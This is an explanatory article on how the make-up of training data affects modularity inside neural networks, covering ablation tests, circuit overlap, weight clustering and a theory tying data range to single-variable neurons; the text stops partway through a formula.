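# How Training Data Composition Shapes Modularity Inside Neural Networks

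## Neurons, features and the make-up of training data

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training sets these weights by running the network on examples and correcting its errors. Modularity is the degree to which different functions of the trained network depend on separate parts of it, so that disabling one part leaves the other functions intact. Data composition is what the training set contains and in what proportions, including which properties occur together and which combinations never occur.

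Researchers connect training data to modularity because nobody designs the internal structure of a modern network by hand. People specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of the internal computations behind a network's behaviour). The structures that result from training vary considerably. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) ask why neurons, in brains and in machines, sometimes encode a single meaningful variable each and sometimes a mixture of several. The composition of the training data is one possible explanation. Others are the network's design, the details of the training procedure and chance.

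### A network that reports what and where

Dorrell and colleagues use a task small enough to work through by hand. The input is an image in which exactly one pixel is on. The image has nine regions of nine pixels each, so there are 81 possible images. The network must output two numbers from one to nine, one for the region that contains the lit pixel ("where") and one for the pixel's position inside that region ("what"). Position within the region stands in for an object's identity, much as a letter is the same letter anywhere on the page.

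Between the pixels and the two outputs sits a hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. The number that it passes on is its activation. Only one pixel is on, with the value 1, so the sum has a single weight in it, and a neuron's activation is simply

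z = max(0, w + b),

where w is the weight from that pixel and b is the bias. A neuron's 81 incoming weights are therefore a table of its responses to the 81 images. The two outputs are weighted sums of the activations, plus constants. Larger networks stack many such layers, each taking the activations of the layer before as its input.

Two different hidden layers solve this task perfectly. In the first, one neuron's activation equals the region number and another's equals the position number. In the second, neuron A's activation is region + position, and neuron B's is region − position + 9, where the 9 keeps it positive. Neither A nor B tracks the region or the position alone, but the output weights can recover both, since the region is (A + B − 9)/2 and the position is (A − B + 9)/2. For a pixel in region 3, position 7, A is 10 and B is 5, and the formulas give 3 and 7.

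These networks give the same outputs on all 81 images, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them, but ablation can. Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a reference value, such as zero or its average, and seeing which abilities suffer. Setting the position neuron of the separated network to zero leaves its region output at 3 but drops its position output to 0. Setting B to zero in the mixed network changes the outputs to 0.5 and 9.5, both wrong. The result depends on the reference value. If the position neuron were set to its average activation of 5 instead of zero, the separated network would output position 5 every time and be right about position on one image in nine. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing the damage with that from ablating an equal number of randomly chosen components, since ablating enough components always does some harm.

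The region and the position are features in both networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, either in one neuron or in a direction across many. In the mixed network, raising the region number by one raises both A and B, while raising the position number by one raises A and lowers B. These are two directions in activation space, whose axes are the neurons' activations, and they are as distinct as two separate neurons would be. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which changing a feature must also change the network's behaviour accordingly. A network may not use a property that can be read from its activations.

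Real language models often resemble the mixed network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) write that neurons in these models often represent many unrelated concepts, and suspect that one reason is that the models must represent more concepts than they have neurons. That cannot be the only reason, because A and B mix two features across two neurons even though each feature could have its own. Shared neurons also do not rule out modularity. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) find functions that use the same neurons but separate directions.

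A circuit is a set of network components, and the connections between them, that carries out a task. In the separated network, the circuit for "where" runs from the pixels through the region neuron to the first output. In the mixed network, the circuits for "where" and "what" pass through the same two neurons.

### How an example changes the weights

Training begins with random weights. For each image the procedure computes a loss, a number that grows with the distance between the network's outputs and the right answers. It also computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step the other way:

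θ_new = θ − η∇J(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights together, J for the loss and η for the step size. In practice one step covers a batch of examples. Under plain gradient descent the batch's step is the sum of the steps that its examples would produce singly, and Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, use this to assign each training text its share in the final weights. Language-model developers use optimisers that carry information over from earlier batches, so for their models the split is an approximation.

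A training example can change only the weights that take part in processing it. When a pixel is off, its outgoing weights have no effect on the outputs, so their gradient is zero. If the training set omits the image for region 1, position 1, the weights from that pixel never receive a correction. They keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if the training procedure also penalises large weights. A neuron also gets no correction from an image on which its weighted sum is negative.

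Examples also affect one another through the weights they share. Suppose that a training step uses data of kind T, and someone wants to know what it does to the loss on data of kind P. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, bound the change in that loss by

−η⟨∇J_P, ∇J_T⟩ plus a term that grows with the square of the step.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so that a small step on T also improves P. When the gradients point in opposite directions, learning T harms P, and when they are at right angles, a small step on either barely affects the other. One neuron could represent two properties that always occur together. If region 3 and position 7 never appeared apart, for example, no training image would produce a gradient that separated them.

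Data could therefore shape internal structure, but there is still little direct evidence from gradients in language models on whether they do. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, argue that Chinese text updates one subset of weights and leaves those for English largely alone, while biology and physics questions, both written in academic English, update overlapping subsets. They infer this from how neurons behave in finished models. Nishida and colleagues worked with gradients, across 18 training runs of small and mid-sized models. They measured how far each text's step moved the model towards its own final weights, and found that literary text aligned better with that direction early in training and scientific and technical text later. In the run they examined most closely, about 8 to 10% of texts near the end moved the model away from its final weights.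 Different kinds of text therefore affect training differently, but this measure combines all the weights and cannot show which neurons are affected.

### What can vary in a training set

The simplest aspect of composition is proportion, the share of examples that come from each region, language or subject. Proportion doesn't measure repetition. A thousand training images from region 3 could all be copies of one image or be spread evenly over nine different images. The second set is more diverse, meaning that the same value appears in more distinct contexts. Sparsity is how rarely a feature is present. Every image in the what-and-where task has a region and a position, but in ordinary text most features, such as a reference to chess or a line of Python, are absent most of the time.

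Correlation between two variables is easy to confuse with missing combinations of their values. Correlation measures how well one variable predicts another on average. If each of the nine images in which the region number equals the position number appears ten times as often as the others, the correlation between "what" and "where" rises from 0 to 0.5, although all 81 combinations still occur. Deleting only region 1, position 1 from the original set, in which each of the 81 images appears once, barely changes the correlation (it becomes about −0.03) but removes a combination at the corner of the range. Dorrell and colleagues find that missing corners do far more to produce mixed neurons than correlations that leave every corner in place.

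### What language models train on

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of one, in a very large body of text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which alternate attention heads with blocks of neurons like those above. The attention heads move information between positions in the text, and the neurons transform the information at each position. Circuits can include both. In the best-known circuit, two attention heads together match the latest tokens to an earlier occurrence and predict the token that followed it, so after A B C A B the model predicts C.

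Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one pretraining corpus in unusual detail. The table gives the number of tokens available from each source, the number used in the final mix, and the ratio of the two.

| Source | Available tokens | Tokens in mix | Share of mix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
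| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

The developers raised the share of code and mathematics by repeating the code three times on average and the mathematics more than four times, while using only about half of the web text. A difference inside the model between code and prose could therefore be partly due to either the proportions or the repetition. Before mixing, the developers also removed exact duplicates, which made up 67% of the filtered web documents, and sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics to control the balance among them.

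"Mixed web text" covers a wide range of data mixtures. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, compare four public mixtures whose share of code ranges from zero to 12%. Ettinger and colleagues kept only English web pages. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a multilingual corpus whose developers raised the share of code from 40% to 70% during the second stage of pretraining.

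Later training phases use less data on narrower subjects. Liu and colleagues define midtraining as an intermediate phase that blends specialised material, such as code, mathematics or worked instructions, with general text, and post-training as the final phase on a small target dataset. Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 5.9 trillion tokens and midtrained on 100 billion, then trained further with example answers, preference comparisons and reinforcement learning. The order in which a model goes through these phases may also affect its modularity. Barez and colleagues report an experiment by Bruijns and co-workers in which a model trained on one task before another formed separable circuits for the two, which made later training to refuse requests more precisely targeted. A full description of a model's data regime, the kind of data its developers trained it on, would include that order.

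### Changing only the data

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and dataset. Under this definition, saying that the data caused some internal structure means that the structure changes when the dataset changes but the architecture and initial parameters stay fixed. The training procedure must stay fixed too, since in the what-and-where task "what" separates from "where" only when the procedure also penalises large activations and weights.

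Deleting a few of the 81 images either shortens training or makes the remaining images repeat more often. A fair control therefore deletes a similar number from elsewhere in the set. Dorrell and colleagues do this by removing images from the middle of the range or along its diagonal.

Anyone can train both versions of a network this small in an afternoon, but doing the same with a large language model is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at market rates. Most comparisons between large models are therefore between different companies' products, which differ in architecture, starting weights and data all at once. The nearest thing to a clean baseline is *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of 45 additional pretraining runs that brings the total to ten random seeds at each of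 five model sizes. A seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Results were largely stable across the runs, with some exceptions. The variation between runs is a useful baseline because an effect of data composition should be larger than the difference between two seeds. However, every run uses the same corpus, so the runs cannot show a composition effect themselves.

### Separate parts, shared parts and shortcuts

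Besides modularity, training can produce reuse, in which the same component serves several tasks, languages or domains. If the what-and-where network is given a third output, for whether the pixel lies in the top row of regions, the region neuron can supply that as well. Training can also produce reliance on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when the data change. If the network is trained only on the nine images in which the region and position numbers agree, it can answer the "where" question from the position alone. It will then make mistakes only on images in which the numbers differ, such as one with region 3 and position 7.

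An auditor, someone who examines a model for dangerous abilities or hidden flaws, has practical reasons to care whether an ability has its own neurons or shares them with other abilities. If it has its own, disabling them should leave other abilities mostly intact. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something close to this: disabling neurons tied to one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Disabling shared neurons can do more damage. When Armstrong and colleagues disabled the neurons most selective for code in three models, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 16 to 24 percentage points lower than when they disabled random neurons, although the problems are in English prose. An auditor who removed an ability to write malicious code this way might damage arithmetic too.

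Shortcuts can also make an audit unreliable. If every deceptive answer in the auditor's test set is also long, a detector built on the model's activations could score perfectly by detecting only length. It would then miss deceptive answers that are short.

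## What it means for a network to be modular, and how to measure it

Neuroscientists learned much of what they know about the functions of brain regions by studying brain damage. An injury that impairs only one ability is weak evidence that the ability has its own region, because that ability may be more fragile than others and might suffer from damage anywhere. A double dissociation, in which one injury impairs only ability A and another impairs only ability B, is better evidence.

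Saha and colleagues apply the same test to artificial networks, using ablation instead of injury. Functions can share neurons and still use separate directions in activation space, so the researchers define three levels of modularity. The levels differ in how freely the investigator may change the axes of that space to find the separate parts.

### Three levels of modularity

The activations of a layer with D neurons form a list of numbers, h. The investigator multiplies h by a D × D matrix Q to get new coordinates, z = Qh, and divides these into a block for function A, a block for function B, and a residual block for everything else. To ablate A's block, the investigator sets its coordinates to zero, applies the inverse of Q to return to ordinary activations, and runs the rest of the network. The level depends on what kind of matrix Q is allowed to be.

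- In unit-level modularity, Q only reorders the neurons, so the blocks are disjoint sets of neurons.
- In orthogonal modularity, Q may also rotate the space, which preserves all lengths and angles.
- In linear modularity, Q may be any invertible matrix whose condition number stays below a limit. The condition number is the ratio between the most and the least that the matrix stretches any direction.

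Each level includes the one before it. Orthogonal and linear modularity are both subspace-level, since their blocks are sets of directions and every neuron may contribute to every block.

The mixed what-and-where network shows how the levels differ. Apart from a scale factor and an added constant, it is what results from taking a code with one neuron per quantity and turning it by 45 degrees. If function A depends on a quantity a, and function B on a quantity b, the activations are then

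n₁ = (a − b)/√2 and n₂ = (a + b)/√2.

The rest of the network can recover the quantities as a = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and b = (n₂ − n₁)/√2. If a is 4 and b is 2, setting n₁ to zero changes both recovered values to 3, so ablating one neuron damages both functions. But if the investigator rotates the code back by 45 degrees and sets the first coordinate to zero, a becomes 0 and b stays at 2.

Rotations preserve angles, so they cannot separate two functions whose directions are not at right angles. If the directions for a and b are 37 degrees apart, separating them takes a linear map with a condition number of at least 3. At 11 degrees it takes about 10. Without a limit on the condition number, any two directions that were not exactly parallel would count as separate parts, however little activity distinguished them. In practice the limit can be loose. In some settings that Saha and colleagues tried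 on an image model, the condition number reached about 10,000.

### A test on recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues ran their main ablation test on recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry their activations forward at each step. Each network had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks, all with more than 95% accuracy. One task requires the network to point in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and another requires it to report the stronger of two stimuli. These two tasks require no computation in common, so a network could in principle handle them separately.

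The researchers trained Q so that a simple readout from A's block could perform task A, and a readout from B's block could perform task B. They then ran 500 new trials of each task with one block ablated at every time step, and calculated a dissociation index:

index = max(0, min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B)).

S_A is the accuracy lost on task A when A's block is ablated, and C_A is the accuracy lost on task A when B's block is ablated. S_B and C_B are defined the same way for task B, with the blocks swapped. Because the formula uses the smaller of S_A and S_B and the larger of C_A and C_B, the index is high only if both ablations are selective.

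Some of the networks used softplus neurons, whose activation is never negative and has no upper limit. Others used tanh neurons, whose activation levels off at −1 and 1.

| Parts ablated | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Anyone who ablated only neurons would have concluded that the tanh networks were not modular. Searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised their index only to 0.08. Both kinds of network had learned the same tasks, so the activation function affected the level at which modularity appeared. The fall from 0.73 to 0.70 is odd, because every rotation is also a linear map. Either the search for Q missed a better matrix, or 500 trials are too few to distinguish the two values.

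The controls are evidence against the objection that a sufficiently flexible map could produce a dissociation from any network. When Saha and colleagues paired the stimulus-comparison task with a version that adds a delay, the best index from any linear map was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. They also trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. The learned linear maps gave an average index of 0.26 in these networks, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.01 for maps refitted after shuffling the correct answers.

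The accuracies behind the motion-and-colour result also show how far the separation went.

| Ablation | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

The two functions are separable, but both lose about 15 points without the residual, so they also share something in it. The index also depends on the task. These are two-way choices, so accuracy will rarely fall much below 50% and the index can hardly exceed 0.37. An index of 0.26 here therefore doesn't mean much less modularity than the 0.47 in the other experiment.

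The evidence for pretrained language models is weaker, because Saha and colleagues tested them by retrieval instead of ablation. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, they learned one subspace for syntax and one for meaning, then checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared its grammar or its meaning. On a scale where 1 means that only the syntax subspace retrieves grammatical matches, the score was 0.33 for sets of neurons, 0.85 for rotations and 0.94 for linear maps. Information about grammar and meaning therefore lies mostly in different directions. No one has yet tested whether the model would keep its grammatical ability if the meaning subspace were removed.

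### Clustering the weights

Ablation tests require the investigator to choose the functions in advance. An older approach avoids this by looking for groups of neurons in the weights alone. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network as a graph in which the neurons are points and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a link. An algorithm divides the neurons into k groups, X₁ to X_k, and scores the division by its normalised cut:

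n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links from group Xᵢ to other groups, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total link strength of its neurons. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's link strength that leads outside the group, so low values mean strong clustering.

The experiments used small image classifiers in which pruning had removed 90% of the weights, and divided each network into four groups of neurons. In networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, about 47% of link strength led outside the group, compared with 50% when the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer. The effect was small but reliable, since all ten networks were more clustered than every one of their 320 shuffled versions. The effect also varied with the dataset. Of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, only one was more clustered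 than all of its shuffled versions, and five were less clustered than all of theirs.

In two control experiments from 2020, researchers trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. The first used 60,000 images, which the networks could not learn, and none of the ten networks trained without dropout (a method that switches off random neurons during training) was more clustered than all its shuffled versions. The second used only 3,000 images, few enough for networks without dropout to memorise, and all ten of these networks were about as clustered as those trained on images of clothing. Random labels contain no sub-tasks for a network to handle separately, so clustered weights can result from learning alone and are poor evidence that a network has divided its work into sub-tasks present in the data.

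Two later papers replaced this one. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) tried to induce clustering through the data by placing two handwritten digits side by side in each image. In one dataset, both digits were the same, and that digit was the answer. In the other, the digits were independent and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so processing each half separately would help. Networks trained on the sums were more clustered than the others relative to their shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such clusters have any function by ablating each one and comparing the damage with that from ablating random groups of the same size in the same layer. Clusters were important more often than random groups, but were not always more important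 on average.

A modularity score can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to separate functions. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped the neurons of 249 digit classifiers by similarity of function. They found that dropout raised the score more than any other training choice, because it made neurons into near-copies of one another, and that grouping neurons by what drives them gives quite different clusters from grouping them by what they affect. Weight clustering can also miss separable functions. In the 45-degree code, every weight between the two quantities and the two neurons has the same absolute size, so the graph has no groups to find even though the functions are fully separable.

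### Selectivity and decodability

Selectivity is how much more strongly a neuron responds to one task or domain than to others. For their recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues calculated it from the variance of each neuron's activation in the two tasks, V_A and V_B:

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B).

They counted a neuron as specialised if the result was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means at least three times as much variance in one task as in the other. In softplus networks 74% of the neurons were specialised, compared with 30% in tanh networks. When the researchers ablated the most selective neurons in the tanh networks, the dissociation index was zero, so the 30% figure is not good evidence that these networks were partly modular at the unit level. A neuron can vary far more in one task and still be necessary for another. Low selectivity doesn't rule out modularity either, since the same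 networks had separable subspaces.

A property is linearly decodable if a linear formula can compute it from the activations. Two functions are separable if an intervention can disable either of them and spare the other. The motion-and-colour networks show that directions found by decoding may not separate the functions. Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal and the one that best predicted colour. Ablating either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, even though the two accounted for 77% and 76% of the variance and were almost at right angles, which suggested a clean division. The networks did not depend on those particular directions, and the researchers needed subspaces of about 15 dimensions to get the full dissociation.

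Two properties can also be decodable without being separable. Saha and colleagues tried to separate an image's identity from its category, using pictures of digits in many styles. Their method had separated content from style, but it failed here, as they had expected, because any subspace that identifies the exact image also reveals which digit it shows.

Decodability does not require the network to have learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Similarly, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a language model with random weights could partly distinguish positive from negative film reviews. The words of a review affect the activations even in an untrained network, and the classifier learns to tell the reviews apart from those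 activations.

### Overlap between circuits

A language model has too many neurons for anyone to ablate them one at a time across many tasks. Researchers therefore estimate each neuron's effect with attribution patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ slightly and have different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Each neuron's score is

(z_original − z_alternative) × ∂L/∂z,

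where z is the neuron's activation and L is the model's preference for one answer over the other. A neuron scores highly if its activation changes between the prompts and the answer is sensitive to that change.

If two tasks have mostly different high-scoring neurons, this suggests that they depend on separate parts of the model. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compares the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks. It defines the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks from the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, and 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

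Such figures depend heavily on which parts of the model researchers count. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models at two scales. They first treated each attention head and each whole block of neurons as one component, then repeated the analysis with individual neurons. For each of 1,000 inputs to a task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of components as that input's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these input circuits.

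They then measured consistency, which is the share of a single input's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over inputs. They also measured the specificity gap, which is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating another task's circuit.

| | Large components | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
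| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components are consistent across inputs but not specific to a task. Ablating one task's circuit harms a second task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole blocks of neurons. Blocks this large probably do work that almost any task requires. Circuits made of individual neurons are more specific, but few of the same neurons recur from one input to the next. Li and Subramani got similar results in one model with a sparse autoencoder, so using parts finer than neurons may not produce circuits that are both specific and consistent. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once.

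The attribution method also affects which circuit is found. Li and Subramani used two methods, and at the level of large components their circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Under one of those methods, circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. An auditor who finds a circuit with a single method should be cautious about treating it as a part of the model.

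### Overlap before training

Overlap also needs a baseline, and the overlap expected by chance is a poor one. Two random sets that each contain 0.1% of a model's neurons would overlap by about 0.05%. Even the 3.0% overlap between tasks from different domains is about 60 times that. High attribution scores concentrate in certain layers, which produces overlap between tasks that may have little else in common.

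Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, measured how much the neurons selected for two grammar tasks overlapped in a 410-million-parameter language model before training, when its weights were random. In both tasks, the model must choose a noun that agrees with "this" or "these". One task uses regular nouns and the other uses irregular ones, such as "man" and "men". For each task, Li and Li selected the top 1% of the model's neurons (983 of 98,304). The two sets shared 15.3% of their members.

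This is about 15 times the 1% expected by chance. Li and Li argue that a better baseline is the overlap of these tasks with a third version, which puts an adjective between "these" and the noun. That baseline was 4.2%, so the overlap was about 3.6 times as high. However, they measured the baseline after one training step. Before training it was just under 3%, which would make the ratio about five. In both measurements, no training data had affected the weights, so the baseline overlap can only have come from the test prompts and the design of the network. One likely reason is that both tasks swap the same words, so random neurons that react to the swap in one task will react to it in the other. Li and Li leave the cause open because their two attempts to isolate it gave conflicting results.

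Training did increase the overlap. In the run they describe most fully, the overlap stayed near its initial level for 17 steps, jumped by about 7 percentage points at step 19 and by 15 points at step 80, and ended between 53% and 61%. In the other run, it jumped at similar times. Individual neurons kept entering and leaving the shared set, and only 165 belonged to it at both step 24 and step 80. Only the language tasks showed lasting increases, and they were also the only tasks the model was clearly learning. Physical-reasoning tasks overlapped with one another about as much as with unrelated tasks, apart from a brief burst. This fits the idea that modularity develops along with learning.

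Li and Li also looked at gradients as a possible cause of the division. The neurons shared by the two successful tasks received 2.25 to 2.73 times as much gradient as those for the adjective version. But their weights did not change correspondingly more, so unequal gradients do not explain the division.

This very small study covers two training runs of a single model size, three versions of one grammatical construction, and at most the first 165 steps of training. The two runs also differed in numerical precision and possibly in other ways. The figure of 3.6 may not hold for other tasks or models. But the case for an untrained baseline has some independent support, because Lange and colleagues found that much of the agreement between their groupings by downstream effect was already present in 500 untrained networks.

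### The minimum evidence for a claim of modularity

Double dissociation is the most direct of these tests, but a failed one does not prove that functions are inseparable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often contain redundant pathways, so that disabling one changes nothing because another compensates. The paper recommends comparing results with randomised networks, reporting uncertainty and checking robustness. Together with the experiments above, this suggests a minimum standard for anyone who claims that a network is modular:

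- State which functions are separate, and whether the parts are neurons, subspaces or larger components.
- Show a double dissociation on inputs that played no role in choosing the parts. Report the collateral damage, and compare the losses with those from ablating random parts of the same size in the same layers.
- For overlap, selectivity or decodability, give the same measurement for an untrained network of the same design. An untrained network cannot perform the tasks, so ablation needs other controls, such as random maps and shuffled answers.
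- Repeat the result across random seeds and across inputs to the same task. If attribution scores determined the parts, repeat it with a second attribution method.

The motion-and-colour experiment comes closest to this standard, with ten networks, ablations in both directions and controls for the flexibility of the maps, but its networks are tiny and its task is artificial. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports ablations in six large models. Its baseline was GPT-2, which is too weak to do the reasoning tasks but has still been trained, so the comparison cannot show how much of the overlap existed before training.

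## When the range of the data gives each variable its own neurons

Dorrell and colleagues developed the most precise theory of how training data could produce unit-level modularity, in which different functions have different neurons. For a simple kind of network, the theory provides a test to run on a dataset before training. If the data pass, the most efficient network that does the job gives each variable its own neurons; otherwise, at least some neurons encode more than one variable. The result depends mainly on which extreme combinations of the variables' values the data contain.

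### Why a mixed neuron can be expensive

The network in the theory is a linear autoencoder, which must reproduce its own input after passing it through a hidden layer. The input is a list of variables, s. The activations, z, and the reconstruction are both weighted sums plus constants:

z = W_in s + b_in and s = W_out z + b_out, with every activation at least zero.

The last condition comes from biology, since a brain cell cannot fire a negative number of times. Dorrell and colleagues also assume that activity and connections cost energy, and look for the network that minimises

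⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²).

The first term is the sum of the squared activations, averaged over the data. The second is the sum of all the squared weights, and λ sets its importance.

Suppose each variable has an average of zero. A neuron's average activation then equals its bias, and its average squared activation equals its variance plus the square of its bias. The bias has to be large enough to keep the activation from going negative on any example. Any larger bias would waste energy, so the best bias exactly cancels the most negative weighted sum in the data.

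Now compare a neuron that mixes two uncorrelated variables with a pair of neurons that carry one each, using the same weights. The variances add up to the same total, so only the biases matter. Let b be the mixed neuron's bias and b′ and b″ those of the separate neurons. The mixed neuron is cheaper if

b² < b′² + b″².

If some example has both variables at their minimum, a mixed neuron with positive weights needs a bias of b′ + b″. The square of that bias is always larger than b′² + b″², the total for two separate neurons. With minimums of −1 and weights of 1, for example, the bias penalty is 4 for the mixed neuron and 2 for the separate pair. But if the variables never reach their minimums together, the mixed neuron can use a smaller bias and may have a lower penalty than the pair.

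### The exact condition

The general theorem covers any finite dataset and any number of variables, as long as there are more neurons than variables. Let s̄ be the variables after subtracting their averages. Each variable must also point in the direction that puts its minimum no further from zero than its maximum, which may require flipping its sign. This is because a separate neuron can represent a variable or its negative equally well, and one of the two needs a smaller bias. The best network then has only single-variable neurons if and only if

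(min w·s̄)² + Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k ⟨s̄_j s̄_k⟩ > Σ_j (w_j min s̄_j)²

for every set of weights w that mixes at least two variables. The minimums are over the dataset and the angle brackets are averages. The left side is the squared bias of a mixed neuron, adjusted for the effect of correlations on its variance. The right side is the sum of the squared biases of the separate neurons that could replace it.

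A three-by-three grid illustrates the theorem. Suppose two variables each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and every combination appears once. Both averages and the correlation are zero. For w = (−1, −1), the left side is 4 and the right side is 2. The left side is also larger for every other mixture of the two variables, so each variable gets its own neurons.

Deleting the corner (−1, −1) raises each variable's average to 1/8, and subtracting that average gives the values −1.125, −0.125 and 0.875. The minimum is now further from zero than the maximum, so we flip the signs of both variables. Their values become −0.875, 0.125 and 1.125, and the missing corner is (1.125, 1.125). For w = (−1, −1), the most negative weighted sum is −1.25, from the point (1.125, 0.125) or its mirror image. The average product of the two variables is −0.1406, so the left side of the inequality is 1.25² + 2 × (−0.1406)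 = 1.28. The right side is 2 × 0.875² = 1.53. The inequality fails, so mixing the variables within a neuron is better than giving each variable its own neurons.

| Data | Left side, w = (−1, −1) | Right side | Cheapest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine points | 4 | 2 | Separate neurons |
| Corner missing | 1.28 | 1.53 | Some mixed neurons |
| Centre missing | 4 | 2 | Separate neurons |

Deleting the centre point and deleting the corner leave the two variables with the same mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from the other. Mutual information ignores the order of the values, and the two datasets differ only in that order. It therefore cannot explain why one dataset produces mixed neurons and the other doesn't.

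The condition doesn't depend on λ, even though a mixed code can need larger output weights. In the grid without its corner, suppose that the network reduces the weight of each separate neuron from 1 to √(1 − ε²) and adds a third neuron with a weight of −ε on each variable. The activity energy falls by 0.25ε², while the penalty on the output weights rises from 2λ to 2λ/(1 − ε⁴), an increase of roughly 2λε⁴. For a small enough ε, the decrease is always larger than the increase, so some mixing lowers the total for any λ, and a higher λ only limits the amount of mixing.

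The condition also has a geometric form. The matrix F has the squared minimums of the variables on its diagonal and minus their average products everywhere else. F usually defines an ellipse, the set of points y with yᵀF⁻¹y = 1. The best network is modular if and only if this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data, the shape a rubber band would make stretched around all the points. For the full grid, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1 inside a square with sides of length 2. Without the corner, the ellipse extends 0.95 from the centre towards the missing point, but the edge of the hull is only 0.88 away. Deleting the centre point changes neither the ellipse nor the hull.

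So data that cover all the extreme corners always produce separate neurons in this model, however strongly the variables are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues call such variables range independent. Separate neurons can also form without data at every corner, since the hull can still enclose the ellipse.

Many properties of text are either present or absent, so two of them have four possible combinations, or corners. Suppose two properties are equally common but never occur together, such as a passage being in Finnish and being in Korean, so that only the "both present" corner is missing. The inequality then implies that mixing is better if each property is present in more than a quarter of the examples, and that separate neurons are better if both are rarer. Proportions can therefore matter when a corner is missing, although they don't when the data includes every corner.

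### The earlier result for independent variables

An earlier theorem, by Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, required the variables to be statistically independent. It assumed variables with variance σ² that range from −a to a, and fixed the total variance of the activations at C. The lowest energy for given weights M is then

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ |M_jk||M_jl|,

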